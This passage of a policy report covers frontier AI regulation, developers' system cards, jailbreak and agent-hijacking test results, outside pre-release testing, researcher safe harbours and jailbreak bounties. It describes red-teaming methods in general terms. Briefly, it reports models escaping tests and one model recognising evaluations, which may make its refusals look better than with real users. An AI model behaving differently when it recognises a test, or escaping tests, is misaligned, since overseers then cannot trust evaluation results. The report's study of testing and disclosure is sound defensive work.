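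The paper's idea of an audit is also broader than the Illinois one. Its auditors would judge a company against regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies, and choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. They could therefore criticise Alder's 95% threshold. The paper also proposes that findings lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, since a model or its filters can change within days. An Illinois report stays up for a year, even if the company replaces the model the following week.

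### Three bills in Congress

Congress hasn't passed any comparable law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. Since then three bills on frontier models have become the main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mostly in who does the testing and what happens as a result.

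| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What release depends on | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Government approval of each advanced model | Meeting government safety standards; the commerce secretary can block a model |
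| Status in early December 2026 | Revised bill, without formal Republican support | New Senate bill | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte were the leading sponsors of its original version, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists as H.R. 9925. Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Without binding standards, an independent tester could establish how a model behaves but would have no federal rule for judging whether it is safe enough.

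The MONITOR Act would settle that by requiring approval before release. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. If so, developers would at least know in advance that they needed permission, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could tell from the June testing order. But both this bill and the FRONTIER Act depend on private verification organisations, so Congress would face the same questions as Illinois about those organisations' payment and competence.

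The SAFE AI Act avoids some of these problems by having government staff test models before a company releases them or uses them internally. This would cover the stage at which the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs linked the bill to recent incidents, complaining that "companies write their own rules" while their models break out of tests.

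Of the three testing provisions, this looks like the best on paper and the hardest to carry out. CAISI, with its small budget and unsettled leadership, would have to place qualified evaluators in every leading company. Government testers don't depend on developers for fees, but a president could put pressure on them. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would begin only 18 months later. If the bill became law in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, half a year after the Illinois audits begin.

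It won't pass that quickly. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill that hasn't become law by then has to start again in the next one, which Democrats will control.

### Should a federal law override the states?

In June 2026, Trahan and Obernolte published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

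Six months later, none of the three leading bills, including Trahan's own, would override stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

There is a reasonable case for a single national rule. A model released in California reaches Illinois the same day, and reporting one incident under three procedures does not improve safety. California and Illinois accept this reasoning within their own borders, since both bar their cities from passing separate rules on frontier developers. But while the three state laws remain so similar, the burden is smaller than it sounds, because a company can meet most of the requirements by following the strictest version of each rule.

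The stronger objection to overriding state laws is that the federal replacement could be weaker. If Congress made something like SB 53 the national standard and overrode everything else, the country's only compulsory audit would end before it had been tried. A federal law with audits at least as demanding would remove most of that objection, and the June draft, with two audits a year, came closer to meeting that standard than its critics acknowledged.

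Under a compromise already in Illinois's law, a developer can comply with the whole Act by following a federal rule that the state has recognised, but only if that rule includes incident reporting and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. California and New York offer something similar only for incident reports. Illinois's approach would give companies one set of duties without Congress having to cancel any state law, but Congress would have to match Illinois's requirements.

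## What developers publish in system cards

Most developers of frontier models publish a system card with each model, and California lets the card serve as the transparency report its law requires. The EU's Model Reports are confidential, and the US testing centre rarely publishes its findings on American models. A customer who wants to know how well a model resists misuse therefore often has only the card written by the company selling it.

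The amount of detail also varies between documents about the same model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary for the launch of GPT-6 Astra, calls the model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the claim and adds the test designs, the results and a log of changes. In the month after the launch on 3 September, OpenAI corrected some health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, removed a chart to reduce confusion and updated several of its alignment tests. Anyone quoting a card should therefore give the date of the version they read.

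### Harmful requests and harmless ones

OpenAI tests how its models respond to harmful requests with conversations modelled on difficult ones from real use. It built the set around cases that its existing models weren't yet handling well, because they had come close to full marks on an older, easier set. The score is the share of replies that stay within the company's content rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, includes these results for the three models in that family (Sol, Terra and Luna) and their predecessor:

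| Category | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 93.8% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Extremism | 92.5% | 96.2% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Hate | 100% | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Help with violent crime | 94.0% | 93.4% | 95.2% | 94.0% |
| Gore | 80.0% | 70.8% | 60.0% | 58.5% |

The scores for gore fell sharply, which OpenAI acknowledges as the exception to otherwise steady results. It adds that ChatGPT limits gore further for users believed to be under 18.

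The test questions are deliberately hard, so these percentages don't show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. To estimate that, OpenAI takes past conversations from users who allow it, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and uses a program to label the results. It predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hard questions about sexual content, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 5% of the time, roughly 70 times as often. Even the lower rate would mean 700,000 such replies in every billion, which matters for such a popular product.

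Neither figure can be compared with another developer's, because OpenAI wrote both the questions and the rules for marking the answers. Comparisons with OpenAI's own older cards are also unreliable. The company warns that policies, graders and datasets change between cards, and in July it merged its "harassment" category into "hate". The columns within a single card are a better way to tell whether the models are improving, because OpenAI has run the older models again for that card.

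A model could get full marks on all these tests by refusing every request, so a card should also report how often the model refuses harmless ones. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI plotted safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones and found that the model improved on both. The July card is less informative on this point. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards against hacking block about ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than earlier ones, and concedes that they hinder some legitimate users. Without knowing how many of the blocked requests were harmless, a reader can't tell how much of the increase is extra safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that Fable's extra safeguards stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can be used for research or for an attack.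 The safeguards will presumably also block some people with good reasons for asking.

### Jailbreak tests and the effort behind them

OpenAI runs two main kinds of jailbreak test. In the static test, it sends every model the same adversarial prompts, written by other AI models. In the multi-turn test, an automated attacker reads each answer and adjusts its approach, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. The multi-turn test is closer to what a determined person would do, and it gets harder to pass as the number of attempts grows. If attempts were independent, a model that resists 99% of them would have about a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row.

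GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every number of attempts OpenAI tried, according to *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese financial news report by 鲍. It also scored 0.980 for safe handling of prompts about severe biological and chemical threats, compared with 0.954 for its predecessor, a reduction in failures of more than half.

The cards also cover attempts to hijack agents. Astra resisted 99.79% of these, up from 96.23%, so failures fell from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 480. In a similar exercise by CAISI, every attempt to hijack the Chinese model GLM-5.2 failed. These results don't show which model is safer, because the testers used different attacks and tasks.

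Developers also measure their testing effort in different ways. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Anthropic reported that several organisations spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5 before its launch in June. These figures can't be sensibly converted into one another, because an expert may quickly find an attack that a program misses, while a program can try far more variations than any team. Both figures would be more informative if the companies also published how many separate attacks they tried and what they found in the last few hundred hours, since testers who were still finding new jailbreaks when they stopped probably stopped too early.

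System cards sometimes include bad news. OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse in both of its new models and that it had adjusted what they refuse in response. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a close reading of the card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI for reporting this plainly but notes that the change only partly solved the problem. He also points out that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that recognises a test may refuse more than it would with a real customer, which makes good results harder to trust.

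### One jailbreak result, line by line

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak test, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is static, and its design limits what readers can conclude from the results.

| What OpenAI reports | What a reader can conclude | What a reader can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Astra refused 91.5% of the attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol 59% | On these prompts, failures fell from 41% to 8.5% | That 8.5% of real hackers would succeed |
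| AI models wrote the prompts and aimed them at earlier GPT models | The prompts are hard for models of this family | How Astra compares with Claude or Gemini, or how it would do against a skilled person |
| Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training | Astra has probably learned more than a list of known attacks | That it would resist an unfamiliar kind of attack equally well |
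| The set of prompts is fixed | Every model faced the same test | What happens when an attacker learns from each refusal |
| The filters that protect the finished product were off | The figure describes the model's own training | How often the whole product fails, which should be less |
| A success for the attacker is any unsafe help | Some harmful help got through | Whether the help was good enough to carry out an attack |
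| OpenAI gives a 95% confidence interval | How much the score could vary by chance | Whether the prompts are typical or the automated marking is accurate |

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat overstates Astra's improvement. If a company collects prompts because they work on its old models, those models will do badly on them almost by definition, and a new model will probably score better even if it is no more robust overall. OpenAI acknowledges this by calling the older models' low scores "expected". The real improvement may still be large, and the multi-turn results support that, but the rise from 59% to 91.5% is not a reliable measure of it.

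A company that plans to run Astra on its own systems with few additional filters can still learn that known kinds of jailbreak sometimes work on the model itself. It should add its own protections, whatever the exact success rate.

### Which version did outsiders test?

A system card can describe several versions of one model. The two in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) are the same model with different safeguards, as were the two released in June. Testing what Mythos can do shows how much harm Fable's safeguards have to prevent, but not whether they would prevent it.

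SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. One had OpenAI's full protections, one had the biological filters switched off, and one had neither the filters nor the model's training to refuse. One test asked for help evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that the version with full protections refused every request. With the filters off, an early version refused only 2.1%, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them in the same condition.

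SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused 100% with the filters off. If the testers had seen only the finished product, they would have recorded 100% before and after the update, and nobody would have noticed that the earlier version relied on the filters. This reliance matters because attackers can sometimes get past a filter, and OpenAI switches filters off for some trusted customers.

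SecureBio also published its timetable, which few outside testers do:

- 26 October: it got access to the model.
- 30 October: it gave OpenAI its preliminary findings.
- 6 November: it received updated versions close to the final product.
- 13 November: it delivered its final report.
- 17 November: OpenAI released the model.
- 2 December: SecureBio published its findings.

The testers had about three working weeks, but only one of those was with the versions closest to what customers got. That is less than the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice, but it left just enough time for a repair.

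Developers now name many of their outside testers. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has sections on work by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and its card for GPT-6 Astra covers tests with the security company Gray Swan. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a passage on a simulated laboratory exercise by Sequitur Research. Anthropic's November card has sections on work by METR and the UK AI Security Institute, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

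Naming an outside tester in a system card shows that someone outside the company examined the model, but not how freely they could report what they found. SecureBio says that OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full ability but left SecureBio in control of its methods. SecureBio also published its own report, so readers don't have to rely on the developer's summary. Outside evaluators can't always publish everything, as the MP Liam Byrne complained to the British prime minister in November. For each tester, a system card could state in one sentence whether the company had the right to approve or edit the tester's publication.

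### Two cards that came late

In 2025, two companies released leading models without a card. Google was one of seven developers that had promised the White House in July 2023 to publish a report, including safety evaluations, for each significant new model. It also signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, which called for companies to be open about how they test. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, and within days it made the model available in the free version of its app.

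Google told critics that the release was "experimental". It said it had tested the model for safety, including with adversarial red-teaming, and would publish a card when the model became generally available. The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. Critics objected again because it was only a few pages long and didn't mention Google's safety framework. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google answered that it stood by its testing and reporting.

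Calling a release experimental is a weak excuse for launching without a card when anybody with a Google account can use the model, though it is reasonable when only a few hundred volunteers are trying it. An attacker with an account has the same access whatever the label. Google seems to have changed its practice afterwards. It published the card for Gemini 3 Pro when it launched the model in November 2025, along with a separate report on the tests under its safety framework.

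xAI had promised less. It too signed at Seoul, and in February 2025 it published a draft safety framework, but the draft covered only future models and the company missed its own deadline for a final version. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no system card, a day after an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company publicly, which is unusual between competitors. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders had no results to check this against until 20 August, six weeks after the launch, when xAI published a card and a final framework.

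For those six weeks, customers couldn't tell whether the company had tested its model. xAI published cards more promptly for its next models, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1. Neither dispute led to a penalty, because each company had at most broken a promise. Since January 2026, large developers have risked a fine in California if they release a new frontier model without a transparency report.

### Grading what companies disclose

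Documents published on time can still be uninformative, and several groups now grade their contents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks, which set out the tests that the system cards later report, on 65 criteria. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, took the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and weighted some more heavily than others. They published a quotation, their reasons and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees with a score can check the basis for it.

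Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. That is probably their most useful figure, because most companies could triple their scores by adopting practices their competitors already use, which is evidence against the complaint that the standard is impossibly high for a young industry.

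In risk analysis, the area closest to testing, even the imaginary company would score only 39%, so the industry lacks good practice to copy. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for unidentified dangers, which is the purpose of open-ended red-teaming. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often use phrases such as "as appropriate" about major decisions. Such vague wording would help a weak framework pass an audit in Illinois.

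The scores cover companies' written commitments, not the safety of their models, so a company that tests thoroughly but writes little about it will score badly. The researchers concede that they checked for the presence of commitments more than their quality, and that their scoring involved judgement. Some of the low scores may also reflect how young the field is.

Other indexes are broader. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index graded companies on 33 indicators in six areas, including their practices as well as their frameworks. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by a university team, scores how much companies disclose on topics ranging from training data to a model's effects after release. In its December 2025 edition, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. The team had changed many of the indicators, so part of the fall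 may come from a harder test. IBM's score is evidence that commercial companies can be open, though IBM doesn't compete at the frontier and may have fewer secrets to protect.

### Standards for reporting a test

Test reports would be easier to grade if companies used the same format. STREAM, a standard proposed in August 2025 after consultation with 23 experts from government, companies and research, is meant to provide one for chemical and biological tests. It lists six kinds of information to report: why the test matters for a real threat, how the testers built and scored it, how hard they tried to draw out the model's ability, how the model performed, how people or other models performed, and what the developer concluded. It includes a three-page template, so using it should take little effort.

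SecureBio's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra show why readers need a human baseline and an account of how refusals were handled. The model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, while human experts scored 21.6%. SecureBio reports that it left out the questions the model refused, so the 61% reflects what the model knows, not what an ordinary customer could get from it. Without the human baseline, a reader could take 61% for a mediocre score and think the model harmless. A reader who didn't know the refusals were left out could think the product was giving out dangerous advice.

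The last item on STREAM's list, the developer's conclusion, is often the hardest to follow. In tests of Mythos 5.2, teams used the model on a difficult task involving viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that 13 of the 16 participants thought the work would have been impossible without the model in the 16 hours available, but no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model hadn't reached its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that readers still don't know what result would have changed it.

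STREAM is voluntary. Outside testers have their own standard for transparent independent assessments, AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio aims to follow it and included a review of its work against the standard in its full report. Testers have a good reason to adopt such a standard, since their reputation depends on readers believing that the developer didn't write their conclusions. Developers have less to gain, because they would have to publish unflattering details while competitors could keep publishing a few favourable percentages. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by requiring every developer to use the same format, and New York's new office may be able to do so.

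### What companies hold back, and why

The best reason for withholding results is that they could help attackers. This applies fully to the wording of a working jailbreak but much less to a success rate, because knowing that 8.5% of attacks worked doesn't tell anyone how to carry one out. Success rates can still show offenders which product is weakest, which matters most for child abuse material and biological weapons. OpenAI nevertheless publishes a score for sexual content involving minors for each GPT-5.6 model.

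Companies also have trade secrets to protect. The details of a safeguard can show competitors how a company trains its models, and a good set of private test questions is expensive to build. In OpenAI's Bio-Probe test, which Turner describes, a model has to predict the results of 21 experiments that seven academics hadn't yet published. The results have to stay secret so that models can't learn them during training, but this means outsiders can't repeat the test. An independent body could hold the questions and run them on other companies' models, which would preserve the secrecy and make the models' scores comparable.

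The names of the testers, the number of days they had and the version they used seem less likely to be commercial secrets. OpenAI published how much processor time it spent attacking GPT-5.6, and SecureBio published its testing dates, apparently without harm to either.

National security can justify withholding more from the public, such as conclusions that rest on classified knowledge about weapons. But the general finding is rarely secret. OpenAI announced on launch day that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without human guidance. After a company publishes such an alarming finding, readers can reasonably ask how well its safeguards work.

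When developers withhold information from system cards, even for a good reason, customers and other developers remain uninformed, and legislators have to write rules based on whatever companies choose to tell them. Withholding information also makes honest companies look careless, as xAI found with Grok 4.

Companies can delay publishing sensitive findings instead of withholding them entirely. SecureBio reported the 2.1% refusal rate after OpenAI had replaced the model version that produced it, so the public learned of a serious weakness at no obvious risk. Delay helps much less with open-weight models, because nobody can recall the released copies to fix them.

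Redaction suits documents that mix sensitive details with ordinary ones. Anthropic published its August *Risk Report* (2026) in redacted form. The report includes a section on what the company redacts, and it identifies one model it covers only as "Model 2". Readers have to trust that the company had a good reason for each redaction, unless an auditor with access to the full text can check, as in Illinois from 2028.

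A confidential report to a regulator is probably the best way to disclose the most dangerous details, and the EU already requires signatories of its Code to provide one. The report protects the public only if officials read it closely and can act on it. A hospital choosing a model can't read it, so developers should also publish a system card.

It seems fairest to decide what companies disclose by type of information. They could always publish the version they tested, the safeguards that were on, the number and origin of the prompts, the time and people involved, and the terms on which outsiders could publish. They could withhold rates for an unrepaired weakness until it is fixed, and keep working attacks private indefinitely. Withholding the rates needs a deadline, or a company could describe a repair as unfinished for years. The EU's Code normally sets a limit of 30 business days for delaying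 outside researchers' findings, and developers could apply the same limit to their own bad results.

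## Testing by researchers who have no contract with the developer

SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's cooperation. Many other testers open an ordinary account, or download an open-weight model, and try to make the model misbehave. Researchers working this way discovered many of the known kinds of jailbreak, and readers have less reason to suspect them of favoring a company. But they have no permission to test, and they often have nowhere to report their findings.

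### Account bans and lawsuits

Jailbreak tests deliberately seek harmful content and try to get around safeguards, both of which a developer's terms of service normally forbid. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found such bans in the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", costing the artist hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions. Losing access is usually worse than losing money for academics, whose other projects may depend on the same model.

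Two American laws could also support a lawsuit against a researcher. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it has authorised, and a developer could argue that this includes breaking its terms. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, and a developer could argue that its safeguards are such a lock. It's unclear whether either argument would succeed against someone who only typed unusual requests into a chatbot, but the risk may deter a researcher without a legal department. OpenAI has already alleged, in its defence against The New York Times's lawsuit, that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

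Some breaches of these laws are also crimes. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as work on security flaws, so it might not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot writes hate speech. It also doesn't stop a company from suing.

The amount of research these risks have prevented is hard to estimate. Longpre et al. drew on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, who described choosing milder attacks and sharing findings only with close contacts. They acknowledge that everyone involved had decided to go ahead with their research, so the discussions left out researchers whom the risks deterred completely.

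### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue or threaten anyone who tests in good faith and follows the company's disclosure rules. In their model text, the company also treats the research as authorised under computer-misuse law, makes no copyright claim, and waives any terms that would forbid the test. The technical safe harbour is a promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise the researcher's account, to offer a transparent appeal, and to restore access if the company has made a mistake.

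In return, researchers test only the systems the rules cover, avoid harming users and leave other people's data alone. They promptly report what they find and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Criminals could claim to be researchers. The proposal deals with this well for lawsuits, because protection depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who sold a jailbreak would not be protected. Account suspensions are harder, because a company has to decide at the time whether repeated questions about weapons come from a researcher or a terrorist. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and non-profits vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. That seems the better option for dangerous subjects, though a company could still favour friendly institutions. Longpre and colleagues also insist that the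 company must not be the only judge of good faith, as it was under Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time.

A company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution, so testing for child abuse imagery needs a defence in statute, like the one Britain has created but not yet put into effect.

Developers have been slow to adopt safe harbours. OpenAI extended its own to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal. But a year later Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. In 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), drew up a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor for other companies to use, according to CyberScoop.

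Lawmakers have mostly let companies decide whether to protect researchers who test models without a contract. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out to US policymakers that Congress encouraged companies to protect security researchers but not AI safety researchers. The EU's Code of Practice protects people whom a signatory has accepted as evaluators, but not those who test through an ordinary account.

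### How a report should travel

In 2025 a group of 34 authors published a fuller plan, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which Longpre and Appel summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). The plan adds a standard report form, rewards for a wider range of flaws, and a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports to everyone affected. Longpre told Stanford HAI (*A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, 2025) that people were either emailing flaws to a developer and never hearing of them again, or shaming the company on social media. The group also urged governments buying AI to favour systems that outsiders have evaluated, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

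Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets harmful chemistry answers from a chatbot for 40 of 50 requests. Under a system like this, the finding would travel roughly as follows:

1. The researcher records the model version, the date and the 40 successes in 50 attempts, which tell the developer far more than a screenshot of one bad answer.
2. She sends a standard report that explains how to reproduce the flaw and which of the developer's policies it violates.
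3. The developer repeats the test on the same version and grades the severity.
4. The developer trains the model or a filter to resist the technique, then repeats the 50 requests, with variations and some harmless requests mixed in.
5. The coordination centre warns other companies whose models may have the same flaw.
6. After an agreed delay, the researcher publishes the finding and gets the credit, leaving out anything still dangerous.

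The warning to other companies should go out much earlier than step 5, because their customers are exposed while the first developer works on a fix. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Both authors test models for jailbreaks, so they would benefit from better terms, but they also know the present system from experience. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that its model had given detailed help with a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

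Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that such silence may have a legal motive. A company that records a serious risk creates evidence that injured people could later use to sue it for negligence. If so, promising to protect researchers won't be enough, and rules may also have to require developers to answer.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduces FLARE-AI, an online form for reporting flaws in AI systems. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and prepares a single report for all the developers, security agencies and incident databases that the flaw concerns. Reporting by hand to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. The form asks at the start about child abuse imagery and directs anyone reporting it to the proper authorities instead of accepting the material. In July 2026, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration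 that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

### Where jailbreaks differ from software bugs

Much of this copies software security, where a coordination centre called CERT/CC has taken in reports, arranged repairs across companies and managed publication dates since 1988. A standard form, a deadline and credit for the finder work equally well for jailbreaks. The comparison is weakest for repairs, because software makers can usually correct a faulty line of code and show that the original attack no longer works. An AI developer might cut the chemistry jailbreak from 40 successes in 50 attempts to 1, while a reworded version still works 12 times. There is no agreement on whether that counts as fixed.

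Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme because, it says, fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both can be right, since a filter may stop a known technique within days but leave the underlying weakness. This is a reason to set the publication date in advance, with an exception for the most dangerous findings, rather than wait until the developer says the repair is complete.

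Software makers also share components, so CERT/CC is accustomed to warning several of them about one flaw. A jailbreak may affect models that have no component in common, and the only way to learn which ones are vulnerable is to try it on each. Doing so may break several companies' terms of service. Nobody can recall open-weight models, but delaying publication of a jailbreak still gives businesses that use them time to add their own filters.

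The severity of a jailbreak is also difficult to rate. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a fuller draft of the scale it was developing with other companies. Assessors still score a jailbreak on the same four criteria, but the scores are now combined into a level from 0 to 4. The assessor may raise this level, for example if a fix is unlikely soon, but may not lower it. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores. One example in the draft is a jailbreak that gets a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell. It would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it is level 0 today because every scanner detects it.

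On this scale, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0 for how easily attackers could obtain it, so a discreet researcher may get a lower grade than one who posts the same jailbreak online. The grade makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but a company that used it to set payments would give researchers a bad incentive to publish jailbreaks.

### What jailbreak bounties pay for

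Axios reported in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that in August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot answers. Two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks.

| Programme | Scope | Payment | Secrecy |
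|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological misuse, on GPT-5.6 and later frontier models | $50,000, with smaller awards for partial success | Accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of company information and ways around account controls, but not jailbreaks | Rewards, at amounts the announcement doesn't give | None stated in the announcement |
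| Anthropic weapons programme | Universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Up to $25,000 at its 2025 launch | Participants need consent to disclose even repaired jailbreaks |
| Anthropic cyber programme | Hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 | None | No agreement to sign; researchers coordinate timing with Anthropic and may tell other developers |
| Google, Meta and xAI vulnerability programmes | Security flaws, but not jailbreaks | None for jailbreaks | Not applicable |

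In July, OpenAI doubled its biology reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The earlier round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), required a single prompt that got answers to all five safety questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. This is a strict test of a universal jailbreak. A researcher whose prompt got four answers would also have found something dangerous, but could count only on a discretionary award. OpenAI's main bug bounty pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

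OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March and accepted reports of agent hijacking only if the attack worked at least half the time. This keeps staff from spending time on flukes, but it also excludes attacks that work one time in ten, which would still be useful to a criminal who can send thousands of emails.

The weapons-related bug bounty in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* tested filters that the company hadn't yet released, so it could repair them before attackers could try to bypass them. Some secrecy is clearly right here, but a secrecy agreement with no end date also prevents the public from learning whether the company repaired the filters and how long that took. The agreements also don't make clear whether a researcher may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

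When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to share details with defenders after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, unless it has a compelling security reason to do otherwise. Jailbreaks may need longer, but these deadlines are hard to reconcile with indefinite silence about Anthropic's own flaws. Platform rules can restrict researchers further. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a company can disable disclosure, which bars researchers from publishing even reports that the company rejected or never answered.

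Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and harmful outputs secret but letting researchers describe the finding in general terms once the model is repaired or a set period has passed. They would also always let researchers tell governments and other affected developers. This looks like the best available compromise, because attackers would learn little and customers would learn which companies repair their models quickly.

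### Red-teaming by the public

Bounties attract people who are already good at jailbreaking. Kennedy and colleagues wanted testers with more varied backgrounds, and their October 2025 paper describes three public exercises. The first was NIST's online pilot in September and October 2024, which any US resident aged 18 or over could join. The 457 participants tried to get as many rule-breaking answers as possible from three language models: a meal-planning assistant, a travel adviser that they had to push into factual errors or nonsensical plans, and a film and television guide that was not supposed to reveal spoilers.

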